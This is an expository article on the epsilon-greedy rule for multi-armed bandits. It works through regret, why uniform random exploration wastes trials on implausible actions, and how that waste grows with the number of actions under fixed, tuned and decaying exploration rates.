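# Epsilon-greedy exploration: trials wasted on unlikely actions, and how the waste grows with the number of actions

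## The bandit problem, regret and the epsilon-greedy rule

Epsilon-greedy exploration is a simple rule for a program that must choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs it does not know. On most steps, the program takes the option with the best record so far. On a small fraction of steps, written ε (epsilon), it picks at random, with an equal chance for every option. The random picks keep the program from settling too early on a mediocre option, but because it makes them without using the record, some go to options that are almost certainly not the best.

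Researchers usually study the rule using the multi-armed bandit problem. Suppose a website has K advertisements and can show one to each visitor. Each ad has a fixed probability of getting a click, but nobody knows these probabilities beforehand, and the only way to learn about an ad is to show it. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. For every visitor, the site must choose between showing the ad that has done best so far (exploitation) and showing another to find out more about it (exploration). The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has the same problem. Researchers therefore use "arm" and "action" interchangeably.

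In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) trace the bandit problem to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor must decide which treatment to give the next patient. Herbert Robbins gave the problem its standard form in 1952, in which each action has its own unknown distribution of rewards and every trial of the action is an independent draw from that distribution. Real advertising is more complicated, because the pool of ads changes and an advertiser may cap how often an ad appears.

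Exploration is necessary because the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose. A website that shows a visitor one ad, for example, never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, contrasts this with picking one stock to buy each morning. By evening the investor knows how every stock did, and so has no need to buy one just to learn about it.

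### Regret

We judge a learner by its regret, the expected reward it loses over T steps by not always taking the best action. The total number of steps, T, is called the horizon. Let μᵢ be the average reward of action i (for an ad, its click probability) and μ* the highest of these averages. The gap of action i, Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ, is the reward lost on average each time the learner takes i instead of the best action.

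A learner that knew the best action would expect to collect T·μ*. An actual learner tries action i some number of times Nᵢ, which depends on chance, and expects to collect the sum of μᵢ · E[Nᵢ] over the actions, where E[Nᵢ] is the expected number of trials. Since every step goes to exactly one action, the trial counts add up to T, and T·μ* can be split among the actions in the same way. Subtracting term by term gives

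regret = Σ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ]

with the sum running over all K actions. The best action has a gap of zero and adds nothing.

For example, a learner might choose among three ads with click rates of 5, 4 and 2 per cent over a horizon of 10,000 visitors. The gaps are 0, 0.01 and 0.03. If the learner shows the ads 8,000, 1,500 and 500 times respectively on average, its regret is 0.01 × 1,500 + 0.03 × 500 = 15 + 15 = 30 clicks. Counting clicks directly gives the same answer, since always showing the best ad yields 500 clicks on average and this learner gets 400 + 60 + 10 = 470. The worst ad adds as much regret as the middle one, although it is shown a third as often.

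Strictly speaking, this quantity is what Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call pseudo-regret. A harder standard compares the learner with whichever action turned out luckiest in the particular run. Luck then typically adds a term of order √T, which no learner can remove. Measured against the action that is best on average, a good learner can keep its regret to a multiple of the logarithm of T, so pseudo-regret separates good methods from bad ones more sharply.

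### How a greedy learner gets stuck

Always showing the ad with the highest estimated click rate is the obvious strategy, but it can leave the learner stuck on a bad action permanently. Computer scientists call a choice "greedy" when it aims only at the best short-term result, and the greedy action here is the one with the highest current estimate.

A learner can estimate an action's average reward from very little data by using a posterior, the probability distribution that describes its belief about that average after seeing the data. If the learner starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the posterior after s successes and f failures is a beta distribution with mean (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), and it narrows as trials accumulate. With this mean as the estimate, an untried action has an estimated success rate of 1/2.

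*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) works through a case with three actions whose true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. All three estimates start at 1/2, so the learner breaks the tie arbitrarily. Suppose it picks action 3, the worst, and succeeds twice. The estimate for action 3 rises to 3/4, while the other two stay at 1/2 because an estimate changes only when the learner tries that action. More trials bring the estimate for action 3 down towards 0.7, but this is still above 1/2, so the learner keeps choosing it. It averages 0.7 successes per step instead of the 0.9 available from action 1, a loss of about 200 successes over 1,000 steps.

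Two successes were not good evidence that action 3 was the best, because the posteriors at that point still gave a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the two untried actions was better. The greedy rule uses only the means, so this probability does not affect its choice.

Nor is the accident rare. Russo and colleagues simulated this problem ten thousand times, with a random ranking of the actions to break ties, and the greedy learner did not reliably end up on action 1. With a ranking fixed at the start of each run, the odds can be worked out by hand. The learner abandons its first action only if failures at some point outnumber successes, which is when the estimate drops below 1/2. For an action with success rate p above 1/2, the chance of that ever happening is (1 − p)/p, a standard result about random walks. For action 3 it is 3/7, so a learner that starts there has a 4/7 chance of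 never leaving. Running the same argument through every ranking, the greedy learner settles permanently on the best action in about 43 per cent of runs, on the second-best in 33 per cent and on the worst in 23 per cent. (In the remaining 1 per cent all three estimates fall below 1/2 and the contest continues.)

The general theory is consistent with this. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) starts from a more extreme example, in which each action gets one trial, the best action returns 0 and another returns 1. A learner that compares plain averages will then never try the best action again. The paper shows that, when the set of possible reward patterns is finite, a greedy learner avoids this failure only if learning the average reward of any inferior action is enough to prove that action inferior. Two actions whose averages add up to a known total satisfy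 the condition. If the total is 1.2 and one action averages 0.5, the other must average 0.7, so the first is inferior.

Ordinary ads have no such structure, since the click rate of one is no guide to another's. Slivkins and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, for some starting data the greedy learner has a positive probability of staying on an inferior action forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. That probability may be very small. The greedy learner's success when the condition holds is a weak argument for using it, because the problem is then so easy that almost any sensible method also succeeds.

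### The epsilon-greedy rule

Epsilon-greedy repairs the greedy strategy with as little machinery as possible. The learner keeps a count of trials and an average reward for each action, and on every step it does the following:

1. With probability ε it explores, and otherwise it exploits.
2. If it exploits, it takes the action with the highest average, breaking ties at random. If it explores, it draws one of the K actions with probability 1/K each, whatever their averages.
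3. It observes the reward r and adds one to the count n of the action it took.
4. It moves that action's average by (r − old average)/n.

Because a uniform draw can also land on the greedy action, the learner takes that action with probability 1 − ε + ε/K and each other action with probability ε/K. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, the learner takes the greedy action 91 per cent of the time and each of the other nine 1 per cent of the time. Some implementations leave the greedy action out of the draw, which gives it probability 1 − ε and each other action ε/(K − 1). The two versions differ only in how they define ε, since the second with exploration rate ε(K − 1)/K behaves exactly like the first with rate ε. The designer may keep the exploration rate constant or let it shrink as data accumulate.

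In the three-action case, this is enough to keep the learner from staying stuck on action 3. With ε = 0.1, it still tries action 1 on about one step in thirty. After a few hundred steps, it has probably seen enough successes from action 1 to raise that action's average above action 3's. More generally, a constant ε guarantees that the number of trials of every action grows without limit, so every average converges to its true value. This is a long-run guarantee, and it gives little information about how much reward the learner loses along the way.

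Russo and colleagues class epsilon-greedy as a form of dithering, which means exploring by randomly perturbing the greedy choice without regard to how uncertain each estimate is. Some other forms of dithering favour actions with higher estimates in the random draw. Epsilon-greedy gives every action the same chance of an exploratory trial, whether it has been tried three times or three thousand.

A posterior is one way to express the uncertainty that dithering leaves out. The other common way is a confidence interval, a range around the observed average built to very probably contain the true average. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins uses an interval that extends √(2 log T / n) to either side of the observed average after n trials. With a horizon T of 1,000 steps, that distance is 0.37 after 100 trials and 0.19 after 400, so halving the width takes four times as many trials. Unlike a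 posterior, the interval requires no assumption about which success rates were likely before seeing the data.

### Contexts, origins and present use

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information about the situation before each choice, such as a visitor's location or past purchases, and the best action may differ from one situation to the next. The learner therefore has to learn a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions. Epsilon-greedy carries over almost unchanged. A model predicts the reward of each action for the current visitor, and the learner takes the action with the highest prediction with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. According to Slivkins and colleagues, even a purely greedy learner succeeds when rewards depend linearly on the context and the contexts are varied enough, though it may fail when they are not.

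The earliest known use of the epsilon-greedy rule may be in Christopher Watkins's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), but the idea is so simple that somebody probably used it earlier. The thesis began from a question in behavioural ecology about how animals could learn the best way to behave from their own experience, given that it is implausible that they carry out the calculations of optimal control.

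Epsilon-greedy is still used because it is simple. Che and McInerney (2025), in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, report from work at Netflix that production recommendation systems still commonly relied on this kind of uniform exploration in 2025. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PinDCO*, describe a system close to the example of the website and its ads, which Pinterest uses to choose among versions of the same advertisement that vary in image, title and layout. A neural network scores the versions for each user, a second step adjusts the scores for the space each version takes up on the page, and epsilon-greedy then replaces the top-scoring version with a random pick on a fraction of occasions. Hao and colleagues use the random picks to collect data, because new versions arrive constantly, the differences between them are often too subtle to predict from the content alone,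 and users' tastes shift. A system that showed only the top-scoring versions would collect little data about the rest.

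## When an exploratory trial is wasted

An exploratory trial usually costs some reward, so it has to pay for itself in better choices later. According to Russo and colleagues, many of epsilon-greedy's trials never do, because the rule fails to "write off" an action however unlikely it is to be the best. Spelled out, their argument has three premises:

1. An exploratory trial is worth its cost only if it can change which action the learner takes later.
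2. A trial of an action that is almost certainly not the best has almost no chance of doing so.
3. Epsilon-greedy gives such an action as many exploratory trials as any other non-greedy action.

An exploratory trial is wasted if it has practically no chance of changing the learner's later choices. An action is plausible if, given the data so far, it has a real chance of being the best, and implausible otherwise. What counts as a real chance depends on how many steps remain. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the best may be worth some trials if ten million choices remain, but none if only a hundred remain. To write off an action is to stop, or nearly stop, trying it once it becomes implausible.

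The third premise follows directly from the uniform draw, but the other two need more care.

### The three-action example

Suppose a learner has tried action 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, action 2 a thousand times with 400 successes, and action 3 five times with 2 successes. Actions 2 and 3 have the same observed success rate, 40 per cent, but there is far more evidence for action 2's rate.

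If the learner started by treating all success rates as equally likely, its posteriors for actions 1 and 2 are Beta(601, 401) and Beta(401, 601). Their means are 0.600 and 0.400, and each has a standard deviation of about 0.015. The difference between the two rates therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.022, so the mean for action 2 is about nine of these standard deviations below the mean for action 1. The chance that action 2 is better than action 1 is less than one in a billion billion.

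The posterior for action 3 is Beta(3, 4), with a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.17. To find action 3's chance of being the best, we can treat action 1's rate as exactly 0.6, because the thousand trials leave little uncertainty about it. The probability that a Beta(3, 4) variable exceeds 0.6 equals the probability of getting at most 2 successes in 6 trials that each succeed with probability 0.6. This probability is 0.004 + 0.037 + 0.138, or about 0.18.

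| Action | Successes / trials | Posterior mean | Chance of being best | Share of epsilon-greedy's random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 / 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 400 / 1,000 | 0.40 | practically 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 / 5 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 1/3 |

A random draw that lands on action 1 loses nothing, since the learner would have taken that action anyway. The remaining draws split evenly between actions 2 and 3, so half of them are wasted. With ε = 0.1, action 2 gets about 333 of the next 10,000 steps, and each loses 0.2 successes on average, or about 67 in total. To overtake action 1, action 2 would need about 500 successes in a row.

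Trials of action 3 also lose about 0.17 successes each on average, but they can lead to better choices later that make up for the loss. If action 3 is better than action 1, it is better by 0.09 on average. Multiplying this by the 18 per cent chance that action 3 is better gives the value of learning its true rate, roughly 0.017 successes per step. Over 10,000 remaining steps, that is about 170 successes, while a hundred trials would lose about 17. With only 100 steps left, the gain would be at most 1.7 successes, which ten trials would lose.

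Russo and colleagues remark that "only half" of the exploratory actions are wasted in this example, and that the problem gets worse with more actions. The fraction also applies only to this stage of learning. After a few hundred more trials of action 3, the learner will probably know whether it beats action 1, unless the two rates are very close. The better of the two will then be the greedy action and the other will be implausible, like action 2, so every non-greedy exploratory trial from then on is wasted.

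A method called Thompson sampling would, at this point, choose each action with a probability equal to its chance of being best, as given in the table. It would take action 3 on 18 per cent of steps, whereas epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 takes it on 3.3 per cent. Thompson sampling explores more than epsilon-greedy here, but it would almost never try action 2.

A stricter test of plausibility takes longer to rule out action 2. Slivkins's confidence interval, for example, is wide enough to hold however the rewards are distributed. With a horizon of 10,000 steps and 1,000 trials of each action, it runs from 0.46 to 0.74 for action 1 and from 0.26 to 0.54 for action 2. The two intervals would typically overlap until each action had about 1,840 trials. A learner using this test would also waste some trials on action 2, but it would eventually stop trying it.

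### An error in the early drafts

The early drafts of the tutorial give two different posteriors for action 3, and the figure of 18 per cent fits only one of them. In the November 2017 draft, Russo and colleagues give the action a uniform prior and 2 successes in 5 trials, which together produce Beta(3, 4). But they describe the plotted curve as Beta(4, 6), the posterior after 3 successes in 8 trials, which has only about 10 per cent of its probability above 0.6. The Thompson sampling probabilities in the same draft, 0.82, 0 and 0.18, fit Beta(3, 4). The mismatch remained in the February 2018 revision.

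The edition that Russo and colleagues published in July 2018 removes the slip by changing the data. Action 3 now has 1 success in 3 trials, which gives Beta(2, 3). The probabilities stay at 0.82, 0 and 0.18, and they are still right because Beta(2, 3) and Beta(3, 4) happen to put exactly the same probability, 0.1792, above 0.6. The slip did not affect the argument, since an action with a 10 per cent chance of being best would also deserve trials.

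### One trial or several

Read literally, the first premise would rule out trying action 3 at all, because no single trial of it can change the greedy choice. One success would raise its posterior mean from 3/7 to 4/8, a second would raise it to 5/9, and a third would raise it to 6/10, just above action 1's mean of 0.5998. Three trials can therefore change the greedy choice, with a probability of about 12 per cent. The premise has to be about what a trial can achieve together with the trials that may follow it.

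Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give an example in which the knowledge-gradient method never tries an action that might be better. The method values a trial by how much it would improve the very next decision. In the example, one action is known to succeed half the time. The other succeeds either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, and the learner gives the better case a probability of, say, 20 per cent. One success would raise the second action's expected success rate to only 0.46, so a single trial cannot make it the preferred choice. Two successes would raise the rate to 0.60, but the method gives a single trial no value, so it never tries the second action and its expected regret stays at 0.05 per step.

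### When a poor action reveals the best one

The second premise is that a trial of an action gives information only about that action. This is reasonable for ads that are estimated separately, but Russo and Van Roy describe a problem in which it fails completely.

Suppose there are K ordinary actions, numbered 1 to K. One of them, equally likely to be any of the K, always gives a reward of 1, and the others give nothing. There is also an action 0, which gives a reward of 1/2 if the best action is number 1, 1/4 if it is number 2, 1/6 if it is number 3, and so on. Action 0 is never the best, because its reward is at most 1/2. But its reward is different for each possible best action, so a single trial of action 0 identifies the best one.

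Thompson sampling never takes action 0, because its chance of being best is zero. Methods based on upper confidence bounds never take it either, because they choose the action with the highest reward that is still plausible given the data. Both try the ordinary actions one after another, and with K = 100 they fail 49.5 times on average before finding the winner, losing 1 each time. A learner that starts with action 0 loses a little under 1 in total. Information-directed sampling, the method Russo and Van Roy propose, starts with action 0. It minimises the ratio of the squared expected regret on the current step to the information the step is expected to yield about which action is best.

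Russo and Van Roy call the example somewhat contrived. It is also an imperfect test, because a greedy learner that calculated expected payments would choose action 0 first and find the winner by luck. With K = 100, action 0 has an expected payment of 0.026 before any trials, while each ordinary action has one of 0.01. (Action 0 has the higher expected payment for any K of 4 or more.) Dividing every payment from action 0 by K fixes this. One trial of action 0 still identifies the winner, but a greedy learner no longer has a reason to make it.

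The revealing action shows that an action can be worth trying even if it is unlikely to be best, but this does not justify epsilon-greedy. In its basic form, epsilon-greedy would use a payment from action 0 to update only that action's average, so it could not use what the payment reveals about the other actions. To use that information, a learner needs a model of how the actions are related. With ε = 0.1 and 101 actions, random exploration would also choose action 0 only about once in a thousand steps.

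In a similar example, also from Russo and Van Roy, a recommendation system repeatedly shows a page of products to a customer of unknown type. The best page for any customer contains only products for that customer's type, so a mixed page is never the best one. Suppose there are 100 types and ten places on the page, and the customer almost always picks a matching product when the page has one. Thompson sampling fills each page with products for a single type and needs about 50 pages on average to find the right type. Mixed pages can test ten types at a time, so ten pages are enough to cover all 100.

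Information can also be worthless. In a further variation, the system may show any number of products, and the customer always picks their favourite from those on the page. Showing every product is best from the start. A method that valued any information about the customer's tastes would instead hide the favourite to find the second favourite, then hide both to find the third. Each of these pages would give the customer a worse choice, and what the method learned would never improve a later page. As the first premise states, what matters is whether a trial can change a later choice.

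### Exploring too often, exploring the wrong actions and never stopping

A learner can waste reward by exploring too often, by exploring the wrong actions or by never stopping exploration. Epsilon-greedy with a constant epsilon can do all three at once, which makes the problems easy to confuse, but they have different remedies.

Exploring too often can be a mistake even when every trial goes to a plausible action. Russo and colleagues imagine a gambler who plays a row of slot machines while waiting for friends. If he expects fewer plays than there are machines, he does better to settle for the best of the first few. The untried machines are plausible, but he has too few plays left for testing them to be worthwhile.

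A smaller ε makes the learner explore less often but doesn't change which actions it explores. In the three-action example, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the loss on action 2 over 10,000 steps from 67 successes to 7. It also cuts the trials of action 3 by the same factor, and half of the non-greedy exploratory trials are still wasted. If action 3 succeeds 70 per cent of the time, it typically needs about 13 more trials before its average overtakes action 1's. Those trials take about 400 steps with ε = 0.1 and about 4,000 with ε = 0.01. Every step spent on action 1 in the meantime loses 0.1 successes, so the delay loses roughly 40 successes with the larger ε and 400 with the smaller. The additional loss of about 360 successes from the longer delay is much larger than the 60 saved on action 2.

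Never stopping is a matter of what happens late in the run. A constant ε keeps sending trials to action 2 after ten thousand steps or ten million. Letting ε shrink towards zero reduces this late waste, but for as long as the learner explores, it still divides its random draws evenly between plausible and implausible actions. Choosing the right actions does more. If the learner explores only plausible actions and the rewards do not change, exploration ends by itself once one plausible action is left. (Changing rewards, or a need for data with which to evaluate other policies later, can be a good reason never to stop.)

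A simulation by Russo and colleagues suggests that the choice of exploratory actions matters even when the amount of exploration is well tuned. The learner chose among 100 actions whose average rewards came from a hidden neural network, and it trained its own network to predict them. Epsilon-greedy did better when ε shrank over time, following the formula k/(k + t) after t steps, than when ε stayed constant. But even with the best choice of k, it did worse than ensemble sampling, an approximation to Thompson sampling. Ensemble sampling trains several networks on slightly and randomly altered versions of the data, picks one at random on each step, and takes the action with the highest reward predicted by that network. An action gets no trials if it never has the highest predicted reward in any of the networks. As few as 30 networks were enough for very good results. Since tuning had already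 adjusted how much epsilon-greedy explored and how fast it stopped, its choice of actions is the most likely reason for the remaining difference. The simulation cannot prove this, because ensemble sampling also changes how often the learner departs from the greedy action.

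## How the waste grows with the number of actions

In the three-action example, half of the non-greedy exploratory trials went to an action with practically no chance of being the best. With more actions, that fraction can be much higher. The number of wasted trials depends on how the designer sets the exploration rate and on how many of the extra actions could plausibly be the best.

### A fixed exploration rate

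Suppose that, at some point in the run, m of the K − 1 non-greedy actions are plausible. A uniform draw gives each of them the same chance, so the share of non-greedy exploratory trials that go to implausible actions is

wasted share = 1 − m/(K − 1)

With one plausible rival (m = 1), the wasted share is 1/2 for three actions, 8/9 for ten and 98/99 for a hundred. The share understates the growth in waste because it cannot exceed 1. For each trial of the rival, the learner makes on average 1 wasted trial with three actions, 8 with ten and 98 with a hundred.

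Adding actions does not always increase the wasted share. Suppose a website has ten ads, and three of the nine non-greedy ones are plausible. If it adds ninety ads of similar quality, perhaps 33 of the 99 non-greedy ads will be plausible, and the wasted share stays at 2/3. The share rises only if most of the new actions soon look bad. For any K, the share also changes during the run, from 0 at the start, when every action is plausible, to 1 once the data have singled out the best action.

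The reward lost to exploration per step hardly depends on K. When the greedy action is the best one, a random draw loses on average the mean gap over all K actions, so exploration loses ε times that mean per step. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) includes a problem in which one action is better than every other by 1/2. The loss there is ε(K − 1)/(2K) per step, which is 0.25ε for two actions, 0.45ε for ten and just under 0.5ε for a thousand. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss stays below ε for any number of actions.

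The time the learner needs to find anything out does grow with the number of actions, K. A given action gets an exploratory trial on a fraction ε/K of steps, so n exploratory trials of it take about nK/ε steps. The table shows the effect for n = 100 and ε = 0.1. The last column is calculated for a case where the one plausible rival is better than the greedy action by 0.1, but its average overtakes the greedy action's only after the 100 trials.

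| Actions | Wasted share | Steps for 100 exploratory trials of the rival | Reward lost on greedy steps meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 3,000 | 270 |
| 10 | 8/9 | 10,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 98/99 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 998/999 | 1,000,000 | 90,000 |

A learner that explored just as often but tried only the rival when exploring would need 1,000 steps in all four cases and would lose 90 on its greedy steps.

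### Tuning the rate to the number of actions

A designer can shorten the wait by raising ε, at the price of more exploratory steps. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, work out the best compromise for a learner that knows K and T but nothing about the gaps. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and split the regret into the cost of exploring and the cost of greedy mistakes:

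1. An exploratory step loses at most 1, and T steps contain εT exploratory steps on average. Exploration therefore costs at most εT.
2. After t steps, each action has had about εt/K exploratory trials. An average over n trials is typically within about 1/√n of the truth, so the averages are off by at most about √(K/(εt)).
3. If the greedy action is not the best one, its average must still be at least as high as the best action's. Errors in the two averages have to account for the whole gap, which is therefore at most about 2√(K/(εt)).
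4. Adding this up over the run, and using the fact that 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is about 2√T, greedy mistakes cost at most about 4√(KT/ε).

Leaving out constants, the regret is at most

εT + √(KT/ε)

Raising ε increases the first term and reduces the second. They are equal when ε = (K/T)^(1/3), where each is K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The exact result also contains the cube root of a logarithm, which comes from requiring all the averages to be accurate at once.

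Slivkins obtains the same bound for a learner that is not given the horizon, by lowering the exploration rate over time as (K log t / t)^(1/3). With a thousand actions, this learner explores on each of roughly the first 9,100 steps, trying each action about nine times. After a million steps, it still explores 24 per cent of the time.

The best regret any method can guarantee across all problems is of order √(KT). Epsilon-greedy's bound is larger by a factor of (T/K)^(1/6), as the table below shows for a horizon of a million steps. The table again omits constants and logarithms, so its figures are useful only for comparison.

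| Actions | Best ε | K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | √(KT) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.022 | 21,500 | 3,200 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 46,400 | 10,000 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 100,000 | 31,600 | 3.2 |

The ratio falls as K grows, but epsilon-greedy can still become more wasteful with more actions, because the two bounds describe different problems. To prove that no method can beat √(KT), Slivkins uses a problem in which all the actions are nearly equal. One action has an average reward of (1 + x)/2 and every other action has 1/2, where x is about √(K/T). With a hundred actions and a million steps, x is 0.01, so the averages are 0.505 and 0.5. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/x² = 10,000 trials per action, which would use all million steps. The learner never has enough data to rule out any action, so a method that could rule out actions has no advantage. Exploring also loses little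 reward here, since a learner that chose at random for all million steps would lose only about 5,000.

Epsilon-greedy also does badly on a different kind of problem, with one close rival and many poor actions. Suppose there are again a hundred actions and a million steps, but the rival has a gap of 0.05 and the other 98 actions have gaps of 0.5. Comparing the rival with the best action takes roughly 1/0.05² = 400 trials. Uniform exploration gives every other action about 400 trials too, which makes 40,000 exploratory steps and a loss of about 20,000. Exploring much less risks a larger loss, because a learner that settled on the rival would lose 50,000. A learner that gave each poor action only the 1/0.5² = 4 trials needed for a gap of 0.5 would lose about 220 in total. These figures are again rough and omit logarithms, but the loss under uniform exploration is about 90 times larger, entirely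 because of trials of actions the learner could already have ruled out.

A lower bound that Slivkins sets as an exercise suggests that the exponent 2/3 comes from exploring on a fixed schedule. The bound applies to learners that first explore for a set number of steps, choosing actions regardless of the rewards, and then use only the data from that phase. Any such learner must lose on the order of T^(2/3) in reward on some problem, even with two actions. The result does not strictly cover epsilon-greedy, which also learns from its greedy trials.

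Splitting visitors into segments has the same effect as adding actions. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) applies the balancing argument to a firm that learns separately about each segment. A trial on one segment gives no information about another, so each segment's exploration rate has to depend on how many of its own visitors have arrived. If there are S segments of equal size, each contributes K^(1/3)·(T/S)^(2/3) to the bound, and the sum is (SK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The bound is therefore the same for ten segments with ten actions each as for a hundred actions without segments.

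### Letting the rate decay

With a constant ε, the random trials never stop, so the regret grows in proportion to T. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, showed that a suitable decaying rate reduces this to logarithmic growth. At step t their learner explores with probability

εₜ = min(1, cK/(d²t))

where c is a constant that the designer picks, and d is a number no larger than the smallest gap, the one between the best action and the second best.

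Auer and colleagues prove that, if c is large enough (for example, more than 5), the chance of taking a given inferior action at step t is at most c/(d²t), plus terms that shrink faster than 1/t. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is about ln T, each inferior action gets roughly (c/d²)·ln T trials over T steps. The regret is therefore at most about (c/d²)·ln T times the sum of the gaps.

The proof treats random and greedy trials of an inferior action separately. The chance of a random trial is εₜ/K, which equals c/(d²t) once εₜ drops below 1. A greedy trial happens only if the inferior action's average is too high or the best action's is too low, by at least half the gap. The chance of an error that large falls exponentially with the number of trials. Random exploration alone supplies a number of trials proportional to ln t, so this chance falls at least as fast as a power of t. If c is large enough,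 the chance of a greedy mistake falls faster than 1/t, and the expected number of such mistakes stays below a fixed limit however long the run. Almost all late trials of inferior actions are then random draws.

The published proof mistakenly counts twice as many random trials as the rule produces after the rate has dropped below 1. With the correct count, the proof works only if c is above both 4 and 10d². Setting c to 6 is still enough when d is 0.1, and the growth is still logarithmic.

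The difficulty with many actions is the length of the opening phase. The formula gives a rate of 1 until step cK/d², so the learner chooses entirely at random until then. With c = 6 and d = 0.1, each action gets about 600 trials in this phase, which takes 6,000 steps for ten actions and 600,000 for a thousand. Exploration then continues at a falling rate. Over a million steps, the learner explores on about 37,000 steps (4 per cent) with ten actions and about 906,000 (91 per cent) with a thousand. The guarantee of logarithmic regret holds in both cases, but with a thousand actions it is of little use for a run of this length.

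The designer also has to know d. Halving d quadruples the length of the opening phase, and the guarantee no longer holds if d is larger than the true smallest gap. A slower decay avoids the need to know d but leads to more random trials. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) analyses rates that shrink like 1/t^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1. The number of greedy mistakes is again bounded by a constant, but the number of random trials is of order T^α. Going from ten thousand steps to a million multiplies the random trials by ten when α = 1/2, but increases them by only about 50 per cent under a logarithmic rule.

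*Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to search for the right rate during the run. It uses many copies of the decaying rule, with rates 1/t, 2/t, 4/t and so on, and a second algorithm that decides at each step which copy chooses the action and learns to favour the copies that do well. This method doesn't require knowing the smallest gap, but its regret guarantee weakens to order √T with two actions and T^(2/3) with more than two. The paper also proves that selecting among algorithms in this way cannot in general guarantee regret below order √T, even when one candidate has logarithmic regret.

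### Actions with unequal gaps

The decaying rule sets its rate by the smallest gap and applies that rate to every action. An action far worse than the best needs much less testing, because the number of trials needed grows with the square of 1/Δ. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives this for a learner that knows the gap between two actions, tests both for a while and then commits to the one with the higher average. The testing phase should last about 4·ln(TΔ²)/Δ² steps. Over a million steps, that is about 3,700 steps for a gap of 0.1 and 200 for a gap of 0.5. Each test of the worse action adds Δ to the regret, so the total regret grows roughly as 1/Δ.

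Suppose there is a best action, one rival with a gap of 0.1, and K − 2 poor actions with gaps of 0.5. Suppose also that an action with gap Δ needs 1/Δ² trials, times a factor that is the same for all actions and cancels in the comparison. The rival needs 100 trials with a regret of 0.1 each, so its necessary regret is 10. A poor action needs 4 trials with a regret of 0.5 each, so its necessary regret is 2. If every action gets the 100 trials that the rival needs, the regret from each poor action rises from 2 to 50.

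| Actions | Necessary regret | Regret with equal trials | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 60 | 5 |
| 12 | 30 | 510 | 17 |
| 102 | 210 | 5,010 | 24 |
| 1,002 | 2,010 | 50,010 | 25 |

As the number of poor actions grows, the ratio approaches but never exceeds 50/2 = 25, the square of the ratio between the two gaps (0.5/0.1). The avoidable regret has no upper limit, because each poor action adds 48. If the second-best action's gap were 0.01, the ratio's limit would be 2,500. Having many actions is therefore most harmful for epsilon-greedy when the top two are hard to tell apart.

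Unequal gaps also explain why Pacchiano and colleagues get different guarantees for two actions and for more. With two actions, the smallest gap is the only gap, so exploration adds about Δ/Δ² = 1/Δ to the regret. Total regret can't exceed ΔT, even if the learner always picks the wrong action. The worst case is the gap at which these two limits are equal, Δ = 1/√T, where both are √T. With more actions, a poor action with a gap near 1 adds about 1/Δ² to the regret when the smallest gap Δ sets the rate, and K of them add K/Δ². Setting K/Δ² equal to ΔT gives Δ = (K/T)^(1/3) and a regret of K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), the same expression as for the tuned constant rate. The tuned and decaying rates thus have the same weakness, since both must explore poor actions as often as it takes to tell similar good ones apart.

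### The cost that no method can avoid

The necessary regret in this example rests on a theorem that Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985. It applies to any learner that does reasonably well on every problem, in the sense that its regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of T. The condition excludes trivial learners, such as one that always takes action 1 and has no regret if action 1 happens to be the best. For a learner that meets it, the number of trials of each inferior action j satisfies, over a long enough run,

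E[Nⱼ] ≥ ln T / D(μⱼ, μ*)

The quantity D, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly data from action j would show that its average is μⱼ and not μ*. If every reward is 0 or 1, then

D(μⱼ, μ*) = μⱼ·ln(μⱼ/μ*) + (1 − μⱼ)·ln((1 − μⱼ)/(1 − μ*))

When the two averages are close, D is roughly Δ²/(2μ*(1 − μ*)), which is why the required number of trials grows as 1/Δ².

The logarithm reflects how sure a learner must be before it gives up on an action. If it stops trying the true best action, it loses a little reward on every later step, so its total loss is proportional to T. To keep the expected regret small, it has to reduce the chance of this mistake to about 1/T. Each trial multiplies the chance that the data are misleading by roughly e^(−D), so reaching 1/T takes about ln T / D trials.

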